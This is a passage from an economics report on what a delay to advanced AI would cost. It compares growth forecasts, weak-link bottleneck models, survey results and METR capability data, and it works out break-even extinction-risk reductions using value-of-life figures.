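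Korinek and Suh chose 20 years for the baseline scenario and five for a faster one to match the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's range for the arrival of AGI, according to Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). In the faster scenario, output doubles every four years, or grows 19 percent a year, which is hardly more than in the baseline. This is expected when machines replace labour. Faster automation makes fast growth start sooner, but the final rate depends on how much the machines produce and how much of that the economy reinvests.

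*GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, introduced a simulation that people can run with their own assumptions. Erdil was the model's lead author. In the model, investors buy chips and pay for research into better chips and software. More computing lets AI do more tasks, which raises output, and investors put part of that output back into AI. Cunningham reports that world growth reaches about 30 percent a year by 2035 at the default settings.

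GATE can produce very fast growth without full automation. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report growth above 20 percent when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and above 30 percent when it can do 50 to 70 percent. They then changed the model so that investors were uncertain, AI companies captured only part of the value they created, and displaced workers couldn't move to other tasks. With these changes, growth was still 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive near full automation.

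In the model's default run, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. Investors in that run spend $25 trillion on AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the difference. Real investors may be too cautious, but the model also leaves out regulation and the robots that AI would need for physical work. Progress in other technologies would make growth faster, but the model omits that too.

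### How the hardest tasks hold back the rest

Most economists who doubt these forecasts point to bottlenecks, or "weak links", which are steps that limit the whole process. If a product needs ten steps and AI speeds up nine of them, the tenth still takes as long as before.

Take an economy with 100 workers spread evenly over ten tasks, each producing 10 units. The tasks are complements, meaning that more of one only partly makes up for less of another. Let output be:

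output = 10 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₀)

where x₁ to x₁₀ are the amounts produced of each task. Output starts at 10. If AI does nine of the tasks in unlimited amounts, their terms drop to zero and output is 10 / (1/10) = 100. Infinite productivity in 90 percent of the economy has raised output only tenfold. If the 90 workers who lost their jobs can all do the tenth task, it produces 100 units and output rises to 1,000, which is a hundredfold gain.

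| Share of tasks AI does | Output if workers can't change tasks | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Most of the gain from automation comes in its last stages, so economists who look at an economy in which AI does a tenth of the work will see little sign of an explosion, even if one is coming.

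How fast the economy grows depends on how long the automation takes. A hundredfold gain means growth of 58 percent a year if it takes ten years, 26 percent if it takes twenty, and under 10 percent if it takes fifty. In each case the gain is a level effect, since growth falls back once AI has automated all the tasks it can. But a large enough gain in a short enough time would still count as explosive growth while it lasted.

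The example uses an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. This number measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and tasks are complements when it is below 1. If f is the share of tasks that AI can't do and workers are free to move, Erdil and Besiroglu's general formula multiplies output by:

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

If people still do a quarter of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is one third, output rises eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that such a combination could well prevent explosive growth, for example if people don't trust AI enough to let it make important decisions.

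They think σ is probably higher, because US studies of how easily capital replaces labour give values between 0.45 and 0.87. But the σ in the formula describes how easily tasks substitute for one another, and it is probably lower than those values. Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that firms can also respond to a change in wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour easier to substitute than the tasks themselves.

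The formula also assumes unlimited AI labour. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computers could run at most about 100 million AI workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force. Output could rise by the amounts in the table only after computing capacity had grown enormously.

The same formula helps explain GATE's surprising speed. Its default settings correspond to a σ of about 0.6, at which automating 30 percent of tasks multiplies output by about 2.5. With that same σ, growth averages 20 percent a year if the automation takes five years, but only about 3 percent if it takes 30.

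### The evidence on weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed the bottleneck argument in a model where AI gradually takes over tasks. In their model, as Davidson describes it, automating a fixed set of tasks speeds up growth only for a while. To keep growth high, AI has to take over a constant share of the remaining tasks every year. In the ten-task economy, automating 10 percent of the remaining tasks each year would keep output growing at about 23 percent. Explosive growth is possible if AI can do all the work in both production and research, but a single essential task that AI can't do would prevent it.

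William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, looked in economic statistics for early signs of explosive growth. If machines were about to take over from workers, productivity growth should be speeding up and a growing share of income should be going to capital. Davidson reports that Nordhaus didn't find these signs. Davidson takes this as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would come within about twenty years of 2021. The tests are weak evidence about later decades, because they used data from before AI could do much office work, and because the signs would appear late anyway if tasks are complementary.

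Jones and Tonetti measured how much automation has contributed to American growth. They found that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Handing a task to a machine brings little gain at first, because firms switch when the machine costs about the same as the worker. The gain comes afterwards, because machines have been improving at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti used answers from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate when each task was automated, a method they call "heroic".

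They then ran their model forward, with AI helping to produce ideas as well as goods. If automation follows the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates at the much faster pace of the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Weak links slow growth in both cases, and the explosion comes only once machines have taken over the last of them. The paper is still a preliminary draft.

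Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to weak links. The speed of automation seems to matter at least as much, since Jones and Tonetti's own model produces explosive growth when they make automation fast enough. Bayesian Investor makes this objection in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), arguing that AI will automate work sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. Bayesian Investor therefore expects growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the model's computer-industry scenario.

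What people buy can also be a weak link that limits growth. A commenter on *On Not Feeling the AGI*, a blog post about GATE, objects that the model has only one consumer good. People who get cheap software don't give up haircuts and concerts for more software. They spend less of their income on the product that has become cheap, so it counts for less in total growth. The commenter quotes an example from the economist Dietrich Vollrath in which productivity grows by 50 percent a year for one product and 10 percent for another, and overall growth drifts down towards 10 percent.

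Farming and computing had huge gains in productivity without causing explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that earlier machines replaced workers only in particular jobs, so labour as a whole stayed scarce. They estimate that people would insist on human workers for 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is about 0.7, that would still let output grow more than a thousandfold. Their reply is a good one for general AI, but it doesn't support a forecast of explosive growth from AI that does some jobs very well and others badly.

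### Models of automated AI research

Much of the work in 2026 has been about a narrower loop, in which AI does AI research and so produces better AI researchers. A software intelligence explosion happens if this loop makes AI improve faster and faster without more chips. The condition is stricter than for the economy as a whole, because better software has to sustain the loop without new machines. λ/φ for AI software has to be above 1, more than three times the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues found for US productivity. Software research may well be that much more productive, but the figure for the whole economy is no reason to assume it.

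*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) splits this condition into two parts, one for efficiency gains, which let the same chips run more AI researchers, and one for capability gains, which widen the range of research tasks AI can do. The usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper rejects this as implausible and instead builds on Aghion, Jones and Jones, replacing capital with computing power. Each part of its condition compares the speed of an improvement with the growth of the resources that went into it, so AI companies' own data could show whether an explosion is likely.

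Shortages of other inputs can stop the loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points to computing power for experiments and data for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds people but also describes a way around the shortages. If AI raises output, the extra income can pay for more chips and data, and the machine-building loop would then keep the ideas loop going. The paper also distinguishes self-sustaining acceleration, where AI progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs, from an intelligence explosion, where capabilities become infinite in finite time.

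AI could also speed up the rest of science. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast. It predicts a century of technological progress in under ten years once AI can replace researchers. If economic output kept pace, fitting a century of 2 percent annual growth into a decade would require growth of about 22 percent a year. But output could easily lag, because drug trials and physics experiments take time however many researchers there are.

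An explosion in AI's abilities can therefore happen without an explosion in economic growth, and vice versa. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* describes Erdil and Besiroglu as doubting that there will be an intelligence explosion but convinced that explosive growth will come. Weak links could produce the opposite, with highly capable AI in a slow economy. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links delay AI's benefits but may hasten its dangers, since an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the financial system. If Jones is right, AI could become dangerous years before it adds much to incomes, and a delay in those years would sacrifice little income.

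### Mistaking a default run for a forecast

People often quote the result of a model's default settings as a prediction. In its 2026 article, AI Frontiers charted GATE and Korinek and Suh's scenario as projections of US GDP for 2026 to 2035, next to Acemoglu's estimate. Acemoglu does expect his figure, but Korinek and Suh calculated what would happen if AI could do all human work within 20 years. Their 18 percent figure applies to the end of that process, which may come after 2035.

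Epoch AI's guide to GATE states that the model's results are not the group's forecasts. According to Cunningham, Erdil told people he did not personally predict that US growth would average 30 percent over the next ten years. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AGI only after 2045. Epoch AI is partly to blame for the confusion between the model's results and its own forecasts, because its launch announcement said GATE "predicts" 30 percent growth.

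| Model | Result | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | at least a one-in-three chance of 30% growth | AI can replace human workers this century |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | about even odds of 30% growth by 2100 | AI can do most or all work |
| Korinek and Suh | 18% a year | AI can do all work within 20 years |
| GATE, default settings | about 30% a year by 2035 | investors spend trillions at once, and AI needs no robots |
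| Jones and Tonetti, business since 1950 | 2.5% a year by 2075 | AI automates work at the historical pace |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | infinite income around 2060 | the whole economy automates as fast as computing did |

To use one of these results in a delay calculation, a reader has to multiply the income lost to delay by the probability that the condition holds and the model is right. Someone who gives explosive growth a 10 percent chance would add a tenth of the income lost under explosive growth to nine tenths of the income lost under modest growth.

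## Choosing a forecast that fits the AI being delayed

A forecast of AI's effect on growth combines two guesses, one about what AI will be able to do and one about how much an AI with those abilities would add to the economy. Most published forecasts give only the combined result. A delay calculation depends mainly on the second, because the policy determines which AI would be delayed.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked for the two guesses separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, so the answers reflect more thought than those in an ordinary poll.

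Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. They estimated how likely each was, then forecast the economy under each. AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as reliably as a human professional and at no greater cost.

| Scenario | Freelance software work | Research | Robots | Economists' average probability | Economists' median forecast of US growth, 2025–29 |
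|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do about half of the jobs that take a person eight hours | AI reviews the literature but rarely solves hard problems | load a dishwasher in some homes, with occasional help | 38.6% | 2.0% a year |
| Moderate | AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days | automated laboratories make incremental inventions | load a dishwasher in any US home as fast as most people | 47.4% | 2.6% a year |
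| Rapid | no human freelancer can outperform AI | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months | do household chores anywhere and the most demanding factory work | 14.0% | 3.3% a year |

Taking all the possibilities together, the median economist expects growth of 2.5 percent a year in both 2025–29 and 2045–49, barely above the 2.4 percent average of the five years before the survey. In the rapid scenario, the economists' forecast for 2045–49 is 3.5 percent, which would make the economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than their overall forecast implies, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. The AI experts expect 5.3 percent in the rapid scenario, and no group's median is close to 30 percent.

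So these economists expect modest growth even from AI that can outperform people at most kinds of work. In 2025–29, annual growth is only 1.3 percentage points higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. This is about the same as the OECD's highest estimate, but that estimate is for far less capable AI.

The economists' main reason is that technologies spread slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. They also mention ageing populations, trade wars and the time it takes to build power stations and data centres. Some add that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey.

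The comparison with electricity is weaker for the rapid scenario than for today's AI. AI that can manage a company as well as a highly competent chief executive could do much of the work of reorganising firms to use it. But it would still take time to build power stations, obtain permits and win customers.

Karger and colleagues also suspect that respondents stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. Their sample of economists was younger and more European than the group invited, and correcting for this lowered the rapid-scenario forecast for 2045–49 from 4.0 to 3.5 percent. Both figures are well within the range of 1 to 7 percent to which the median economist gives an 80 percent chance in that scenario.

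### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Cunningham had concluded from published forecasts that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger and colleagues tested this with a variance decomposition, which divides the total spread of the forecasts among its causes. For the economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–29, the result was:

| Cause | Share of the total spread |
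|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Their disagreements with one another are almost entirely about what AI would do to the economy, which is the opposite of Cunningham's conclusion.

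But disagreement about AI's abilities can't matter much in this sample, because these economists think even very capable AI would change growth only a little. Their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario are about one percentage point higher than for the other two combined, so an economist who raised the chance of rapid progress from 10 to 20 percent would raise the overall forecast by only about 0.1 percentage points.

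An invented example in the paper's appendix gives the opposite result. Two forecasters expect growth of 8 and 6 percent in the rapid scenario, but one gives that scenario a 40 percent chance and the other 10 percent. Their disagreement about AI's abilities accounts for 11 percent of the total spread, and their disagreement about its economic effects accounts for 3 percent. The survey result therefore holds for those who expect modest effects but may not hold for a group that includes people who expect explosive growth.

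The scenarios are also broad. The rapid one has no upper limit, so two economists could forecast different growth because they imagined different AI. Karger and colleagues accept that this would weaken their case against Cunningham. They think the effect is small, because the respondents' written explanations show that they imagined fairly similar AI.

Cunningham's conclusion fits the published models better. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025), he points out that Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's both effectively assume that AI will not improve. He knew of only two concrete economic forecasts for AGI, GATE and the one by Korinek and Suh. Karger and colleagues agree that Acemoglu and the theorists of explosive growth apply similar economics to very different kinds of AI.

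Even specialists may find it hard to take a scenario like the rapid one literally. In his April 2026 draft *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham writes that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can. When he did ask, he concluded that "things would go bananas." If some of the surveyed economists had not asked that question either, their forecasts for the rapid scenario may be too low.

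### How capable AI was in late 2026

The scenarios describe 2030, but some of their criteria can be compared with tests of current models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and finds that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

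On these tasks, AI has passed the slow scenario's software criterion of doing about half of eight-hour jobs. The moderate scenario requires AI to do almost all jobs that take up to five days, or 40 working hours. At the current rate of doubling, the horizon would reach 40 hours in about two months, but a model with that horizon would still fail half of 40-hour tasks.

The trend is more certain than the 27-hour figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the normal difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

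Everyday work is also harder for AI than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates of AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

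The Remote Labor Index matches the wording of the scenarios more closely, because it tests AI on freelance projects that clients paid for. It measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best AI scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent. The projects are not all software jobs, but 41.3 percent is much nearer to the "about half" of the slow scenario than to the "almost all" of the moderate one.

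Neither test covers robots. For work at a computer, AI seems to have roughly met the slow scenario's criteria four years early, so the 38.6 percent chance economists gave slow progress now looks too high. Another expert panel, which answered in February 2026, already thought rapid progress more likely than the survey's respondents did. Yet Karger and colleagues found little difference between the two groups' economic forecasts.

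A delay starting in 2027 would hold back systems more capable than any of these. Forecasts based on 2023 models, such as Acemoglu's, therefore leave out most of what the delay would postpone.

### Why US growth data cannot settle the question

Axios reported in November that US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Part of that growth came from investment in data centres and other equipment for AI. This spending is a cost of producing AI, and it raises GDP whether or not the AI is useful. Productivity is a better measure of the gains from using AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1 percent from a year earlier, compared with an average of 1.9 percent a year in the five years before the survey.

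A difference of 0.2 points is too small to tell the modest forecasts apart. Acemoglu's forecast implies about 0.1 points of extra productivity growth a year and the OECD's implies 0.4 to 1.3, but productivity growth often changes by more than a point from one year to the next for other reasons. If annual productivity growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, economists would need about 25 years of data to detect a gain of 0.6 points with the usual statistical confidence, even if they knew exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI.

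Explosive growth would be obvious within a year or two of starting. But current growth figures are weak evidence against it, because in most of the models the large gains come only in the last stages of automation. GATE's default run is an exception, and next year's data can test its figure of 23 percent world growth in 2027.

Workers' share of income is falling, but this doesn't favour either forecast. Nordhaus looked for a falling share as one sign of explosive growth, but Acemoglu also expects AI to shift income from workers to owners of capital. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times, and 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

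Interest rates give some evidence of what investors expect. Cunningham cites an argument by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish that real interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to transform the economy, because people have less reason to save if they expect to become much richer soon or to die soon. As of October 2025, rates had not risen in this way. This suggests most investors expected neither outcome soon, but investors can be wrong.

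AI Frontiers argues that data can already test the forecasts' assumptions, starting with which jobs AI can automate. Records of which tasks firms have fully handed to AI should show which forecast is right sooner than GDP will. Acemoglu expects AI to take on about 5 percent of tasks in a decade, so a share of 20 percent by 2030 would refute his forecast even if GDP had barely risen.

### Matching the cost to the danger

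Anyone weighing the economic loss from a delay against the danger it reduces has to estimate both for the same kind of AI. Acemoglu's estimate is for tools that affect about 5 percent of tasks. The catastrophe people usually want to prevent would come from far more capable systems that could do most human work and carry out long plans without supervision.

If AI tools raise GDP once by 1.5 percent, the top of Acemoglu's range, postponing them by a year costs about $1,300 per person. Suppose that postponing general AI by a year costs $200,000 per person. Suppose also that general AI has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone and that the tools have none. With a value of a statistical life of $10 million, the four possible combinations are:

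| Cost taken from | Danger taken from | Break-even risk reduction | Starting risk | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Tools | 0.013 points | 0% | Delaying the tools is never worthwhile |
| General AI | General AI | 2 points | 5% | Delaying general AI is worthwhile if it removes two fifths of the risk |
| Tools | General AI | 0.013 points | 5% | Almost any delay is worthwhile |
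| General AI | Tools | 2 points | 0% | No delay is ever worthwhile |

Only the first two rows describe a real choice. The third understates the cost of delaying general AI by a factor of about 150. People make this mistake when they cite Acemoglu to argue that a pause would cost almost nothing, then justify the pause by the risk of human extinction. The fourth row shows the opposite mistake of promising explosive growth from future AI while judging its danger by today's chatbots.

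The rule doesn't require a dangerous AI to bring explosive growth. The economists' rapid-scenario forecast is modest, but it assumes highly capable AI, so it can properly be paired with a large risk. Someone who accepts that forecast can argue that delaying dangerous AI would sacrifice fairly little growth, but Acemoglu's estimate can't be used to support that argument.

Jones has remarked that large gains and large risks are likely to occur together. An AI that can run a laboratory could speed up the search for cures and also help somebody make a biological weapon. Explosive growth with negligible danger is therefore unlikely, unless developers have first learned to make such systems safe. Modest growth with great danger is more plausible, at least for some years, if Jones is right that weak links hold back the benefits more than the harms.

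The rapid-scenario forecasts need correcting before they are used in a delay calculation, because some of the economists lowered them to account for the chance that AI might cause social collapse or human extinction. The calculation already counts the extinction risk removed by delay as a benefit, so it should estimate the growth lost to delay assuming no catastrophe. Otherwise the same danger counts twice in favour of waiting. The correction is probably small for a median forecast, since a small chance of disaster hardly moves the middle of a person's range.

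The forecast also has to cover the right years. Cunningham summarises Korinek and Suh's scenario as a tripling of GDP over 15 years, which averages 7.6 percent growth a year. Applying the scenario's final growth rate of 18 percent from the first year would therefore overstate the cost of a delay.

### When a policy still allows specialised tools

Under a narrow-only policy, people keep their specialised tools, such as programs that read X-rays or design proteins. Let s be the share of general AI's benefit that these tools would deliver anyway. Then:

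cost of a narrow-only policy = (1 − s) × cost of delaying all the benefits of general AI

With the $200,000 from the example above, the results are:

| Share that tools still deliver (s) | Cost of a one-year delay per person | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200,000 | 2 points |
| 0.3 | $140,000 | 1.4 points |
| 0.9 | $20,000 | 0.2 points |

The break-even is seven times as high at s = 0.3 as at s = 0.9, so the case for a narrow-only policy depends heavily on s.

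Sytsma's simulations come closest to measuring how much of AI's growth gain tools alone would deliver. General AI added 3.8 percentage points a year to growth in these simulations, on top of what tools added. If tools alone add 0.4 to 1.3 points, as the OECD estimates for the United States, they deliver a tenth to a quarter of the total gain. This share is probably too low, because Sytsma assumed a smooth transition to general AI.

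The survey by Karger and colleagues suggests that people would keep a higher share of the gain from AI. If a narrow-only policy held AI at the level of the moderate scenario, growth in 2025–29 would be 0.6 percentage points higher than in the slow scenario. It would be 1.3 points higher in the rapid scenario, so people would keep nearly half of the gain. Counting what AI already adds in the slow scenario would raise the share further. But AI in the moderate scenario can manage projects lasting several days and run parts of a business, which a strict narrow-only policy might forbid.

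Theory gives reasons for both a low and a high s. If weak links limit the economy, s is low, because specialised tools may never take over the last few tasks, where most of the gain lies. But if GATE is right that automating 30 percent of tasks is enough for very fast growth, a good collection of specialised tools might automate that many, and s could be high.

The value of s also has to fit the growth forecast. If general AI would raise growth from 2 to 30 percent a year, setting s at 0.9 means that specialised tools alone would add 25 points. Hardly anyone who expects explosive growth from replacing all human labour believes that. If general AI would add only 1.3 points, the same s means that tools would add 1.2, which is within the OECD's range. A high s therefore fits a modest forecast best. This means that allowing specialised tools avoids the largest share of the loss from a delay when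 that loss is already fairly small, and a much smaller share when general AI would bring explosive growth.

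## The break-even risk reduction in money

If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US GDP per head (about $85,000 when Jones wrote in 2025). A delay that removed one percentage point of extinction risk would therefore be worthwhile even if it cost everyone a year's income. Most forecasts of AI's effect on growth imply that a year's delay would cost far less than that, but a few imply several times more.

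### Jones's estimate of what to spend on safety

Jones asks how much to spend on safety if developers are going to build AI anyway. In his model, people face a single risk of extinction about ten years from now. Until then, they divide their income between consumption and work that lowers the risk. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

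Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years of consumption for an average American. Jones uses an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, both of which he treats as lower bounds, and gets 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8 percent of GDP.

His full model replaces the single effectiveness figure with a curve:

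risk = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

Here x is safety spending, δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, and α measures how quickly money removes it. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent and φ is a half. Spending a year's GDP lowers the risk to 0.75 percent, according to Jones's slides. Optimal spending in the model is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If the starting risk is 0.5 percent, optimal spending falls to 8.3 percent of GDP, and if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, it falls to 5.9 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to lower it.

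These recommendations are inconsistent with valuing a life at $10 million. In the baseline, giving up a year's GDP costs each person $85,000 and lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 at that value. Giving up 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs each person $134,000 and lowers the risk by 0.33 points, which is worth $33,000.

The model counts ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but subtracts only one year of that spending from people's consumption. If it subtracted all ten years, recommended spending in the baseline would fall from 15.8 percent of GDP to zero. With a starting risk of 5 percent, the lower of the two medians in the expert survey Jones cites, recommended spending in the corrected model would be about 8 percent of GDP a year. Spending on that scale is therefore justified only if the risk is well above 1 percent or can be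 reduced more cheaply than Jones assumes.

Smaller budgets are much easier to justify. In his slides, Jones suggests spending $100 billion, or about $300 per American, which would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.003 percentage points. He told Gilson that the right amount is at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Spending that much for ten years would have to lower the risk by about 0.09 percentage points to break even.

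Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of the population. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous, so he suggests a similar sacrifice could make sense. The comparison shows that people will accept a large economic loss to reduce a risk of this size, but not that the loss was worthwhile. Jones himself says there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. At today's GDP, 4 percent is about $1.3 trillion. If a life is valued at $10 million, a sacrifice of that size would have to prevent 128,000 deaths to break even.

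### Why a delay costs D × L

Suppose AI eventually makes the economy larger by a share L than it would have been without AI. If a delay makes every part of that gain arrive D years late, then:

cost of the delay = D × L years of GDP

On a graph of AI's gain over time, the curve starts at zero, climbs to L and levels off. A delay of D years shifts the whole curve to the right by that much. The total loss is the area between the two curves. The gap between them is D years wide at every height from zero to L, so the area is D × L.

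If AI raises GDP by a further 0.6 percent each year for ten years, the eventual gain is 6 percent. A one-year delay leaves the economy 0.6 percent smaller than it would have been in each of ten years, after which it catches up. The total loss is 6 percent of one year's GDP. The loss would be the same if the whole gain had come at once, because the delay would then cost 6 percent in a single year. The cost of the delay therefore depends on the eventual size of the gain, not on how quickly firms adopt AI.

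This holds exactly if the discount rate equals the economy's growth rate without AI. If both are 2 percent, discounting cancels growth, so losing 1 percent of GDP costs the same in present value whenever it happens. According to Karger and colleagues, 2 percent is also the usual medium-run growth forecast, while long-run forecasts are typically 1.7 percent.

Opponents of a pause sometimes treat the lost growth as lost for good. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, Clancy calculates what Americans would gain if growth were 2.1 percent instead of 2 percent for a single year. Each person would get an extra $90 in the first year and, because later growth builds on that gain, in every year after. Over the average American's remaining 25 working years, the extra income comes to $765 billion nationwide. Krier (2026) applies this reasoning to pausing AI and worries about "the enormous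 cumulative value that would get lost over time."

Krier's argument holds if AI has a growth effect but overstates the loss if AI has a level effect. In the example above, a delayed economy that stayed 0.6 percent smaller for 25 years would lose 15 percent of a year's GDP. If it caught up after ten years, it would lose only 6 percent.

### The break-even for each forecast

There are about 340 million Americans. At $10 million each, their lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion, or about 106 years of a GDP of $32 trillion. (The St. Louis Fed's *Quick Reference Tables* put GDP at an annual rate of $32.5 trillion in the second quarter of 2026.) So:

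break-even risk reduction = D × L / 106

The 106 is the VSL divided by GDP per head, which is now about $94,000. Population cancels out. People in a country with half the income would have the same break-even risk reduction if they valued their lives at half as much.

The table applies the formula to a one-year delay, using growth figures from the forecasts described earlier. The break-evens are this report's own calculations, and none of the forecasters has published them.

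| Forecast | Eventual gain in output (L) | Cost per person | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% | $620 | 0.006 points |
| 0.6 points a year for ten years (top of the OECD's 2024 range) | 6% | $5,700 | 0.06 points |
| 1.3 points a year for ten years (top of the OECD's 2025 range) | 13.5% | $12,700 | 0.13 points |
| Economists' rapid scenario (Karger and colleagues) | 25% by 2050 | $23,500 | 0.24 points |
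| 18% growth for ten years instead of 2% | 329% | $310,000 | 3.1 points |
| 30% growth for ten years instead of 2% | 1,031% | $970,000 | 9.7 points |

The last break-even risk reduction is more than 1,500 times the first. If the starting risk is 5 percent, a one-year delay breaks even under Acemoglu's forecast if it removes about a thousandth of that risk. With 18 percent growth, it has to remove about three fifths. With 30 percent growth, no one-year delay can break even, because it would have to remove more than the whole risk.

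The first two rows use TFP. GDP would rise about 1.5 times as much as TFP, so using GDP instead would raise the break-evens to about 0.01 and 0.09 points. The figure for the rapid scenario is too low if AI's gain keeps growing after 2050.

The last two rows also depend on an assumption about how long the fast growth lasts. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, output triples over 15 years, compared with growth of about a third without AI. With these figures, the break-even is about 1.2 points. In the extreme scenario of a newer model from the Anthropic Institute, by Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030. The break-even would be 0.12 points if growth stayed that high for one year, and 2.2 points if it lasted for ten.

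The table leaves out the extra year of life that a delay gives people if AI is going to kill them when it arrives. With a starting risk of 5 percent, that year is worth $12,500 a person. This is more than the expected income lost in any of the first three rows, so in those scenarios the delay would be worthwhile even if it didn't lower the risk. The break-even for the rapid scenario would drop from 0.24 to about 0.10 percentage points.

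But the first three forecasts mostly describe AI tools that nobody expects to kill everyone, so the rapid scenario is the only one of the four that fits a 5 percent risk.

### Other discount rates and values of life

A discount rate above 2 percent lowers the cost of a delay, because some of the lost income would have come years later. It doesn't change the VSL, which measures what people pay today for a lower risk and so already reflects how much they discount their own future.

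At a discount rate of 5 percent, the break-even risk reduction falls by about 14 percent for the modest forecast of 0.6 points a year and by 19 percent, from 9.7 to 7.9 points, for the explosive forecast of 30 percent growth. At 12 percent, it falls by 38 percent for the modest forecast and by 48 percent, to 5.0 points, for the explosive one. A higher discount rate lowers the break-even more for explosive growth because more of the gains come late.

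The $10 million VSL is also out of date. The U.S. Department of Transportation adjusts its figure for changes in prices and real incomes, and uses $14.2 million for 2025. Using that figure lowers every break-even in the table by 30 percent. With 18 percent growth, for example, the break-even falls from 3.1 to 2.2 points.

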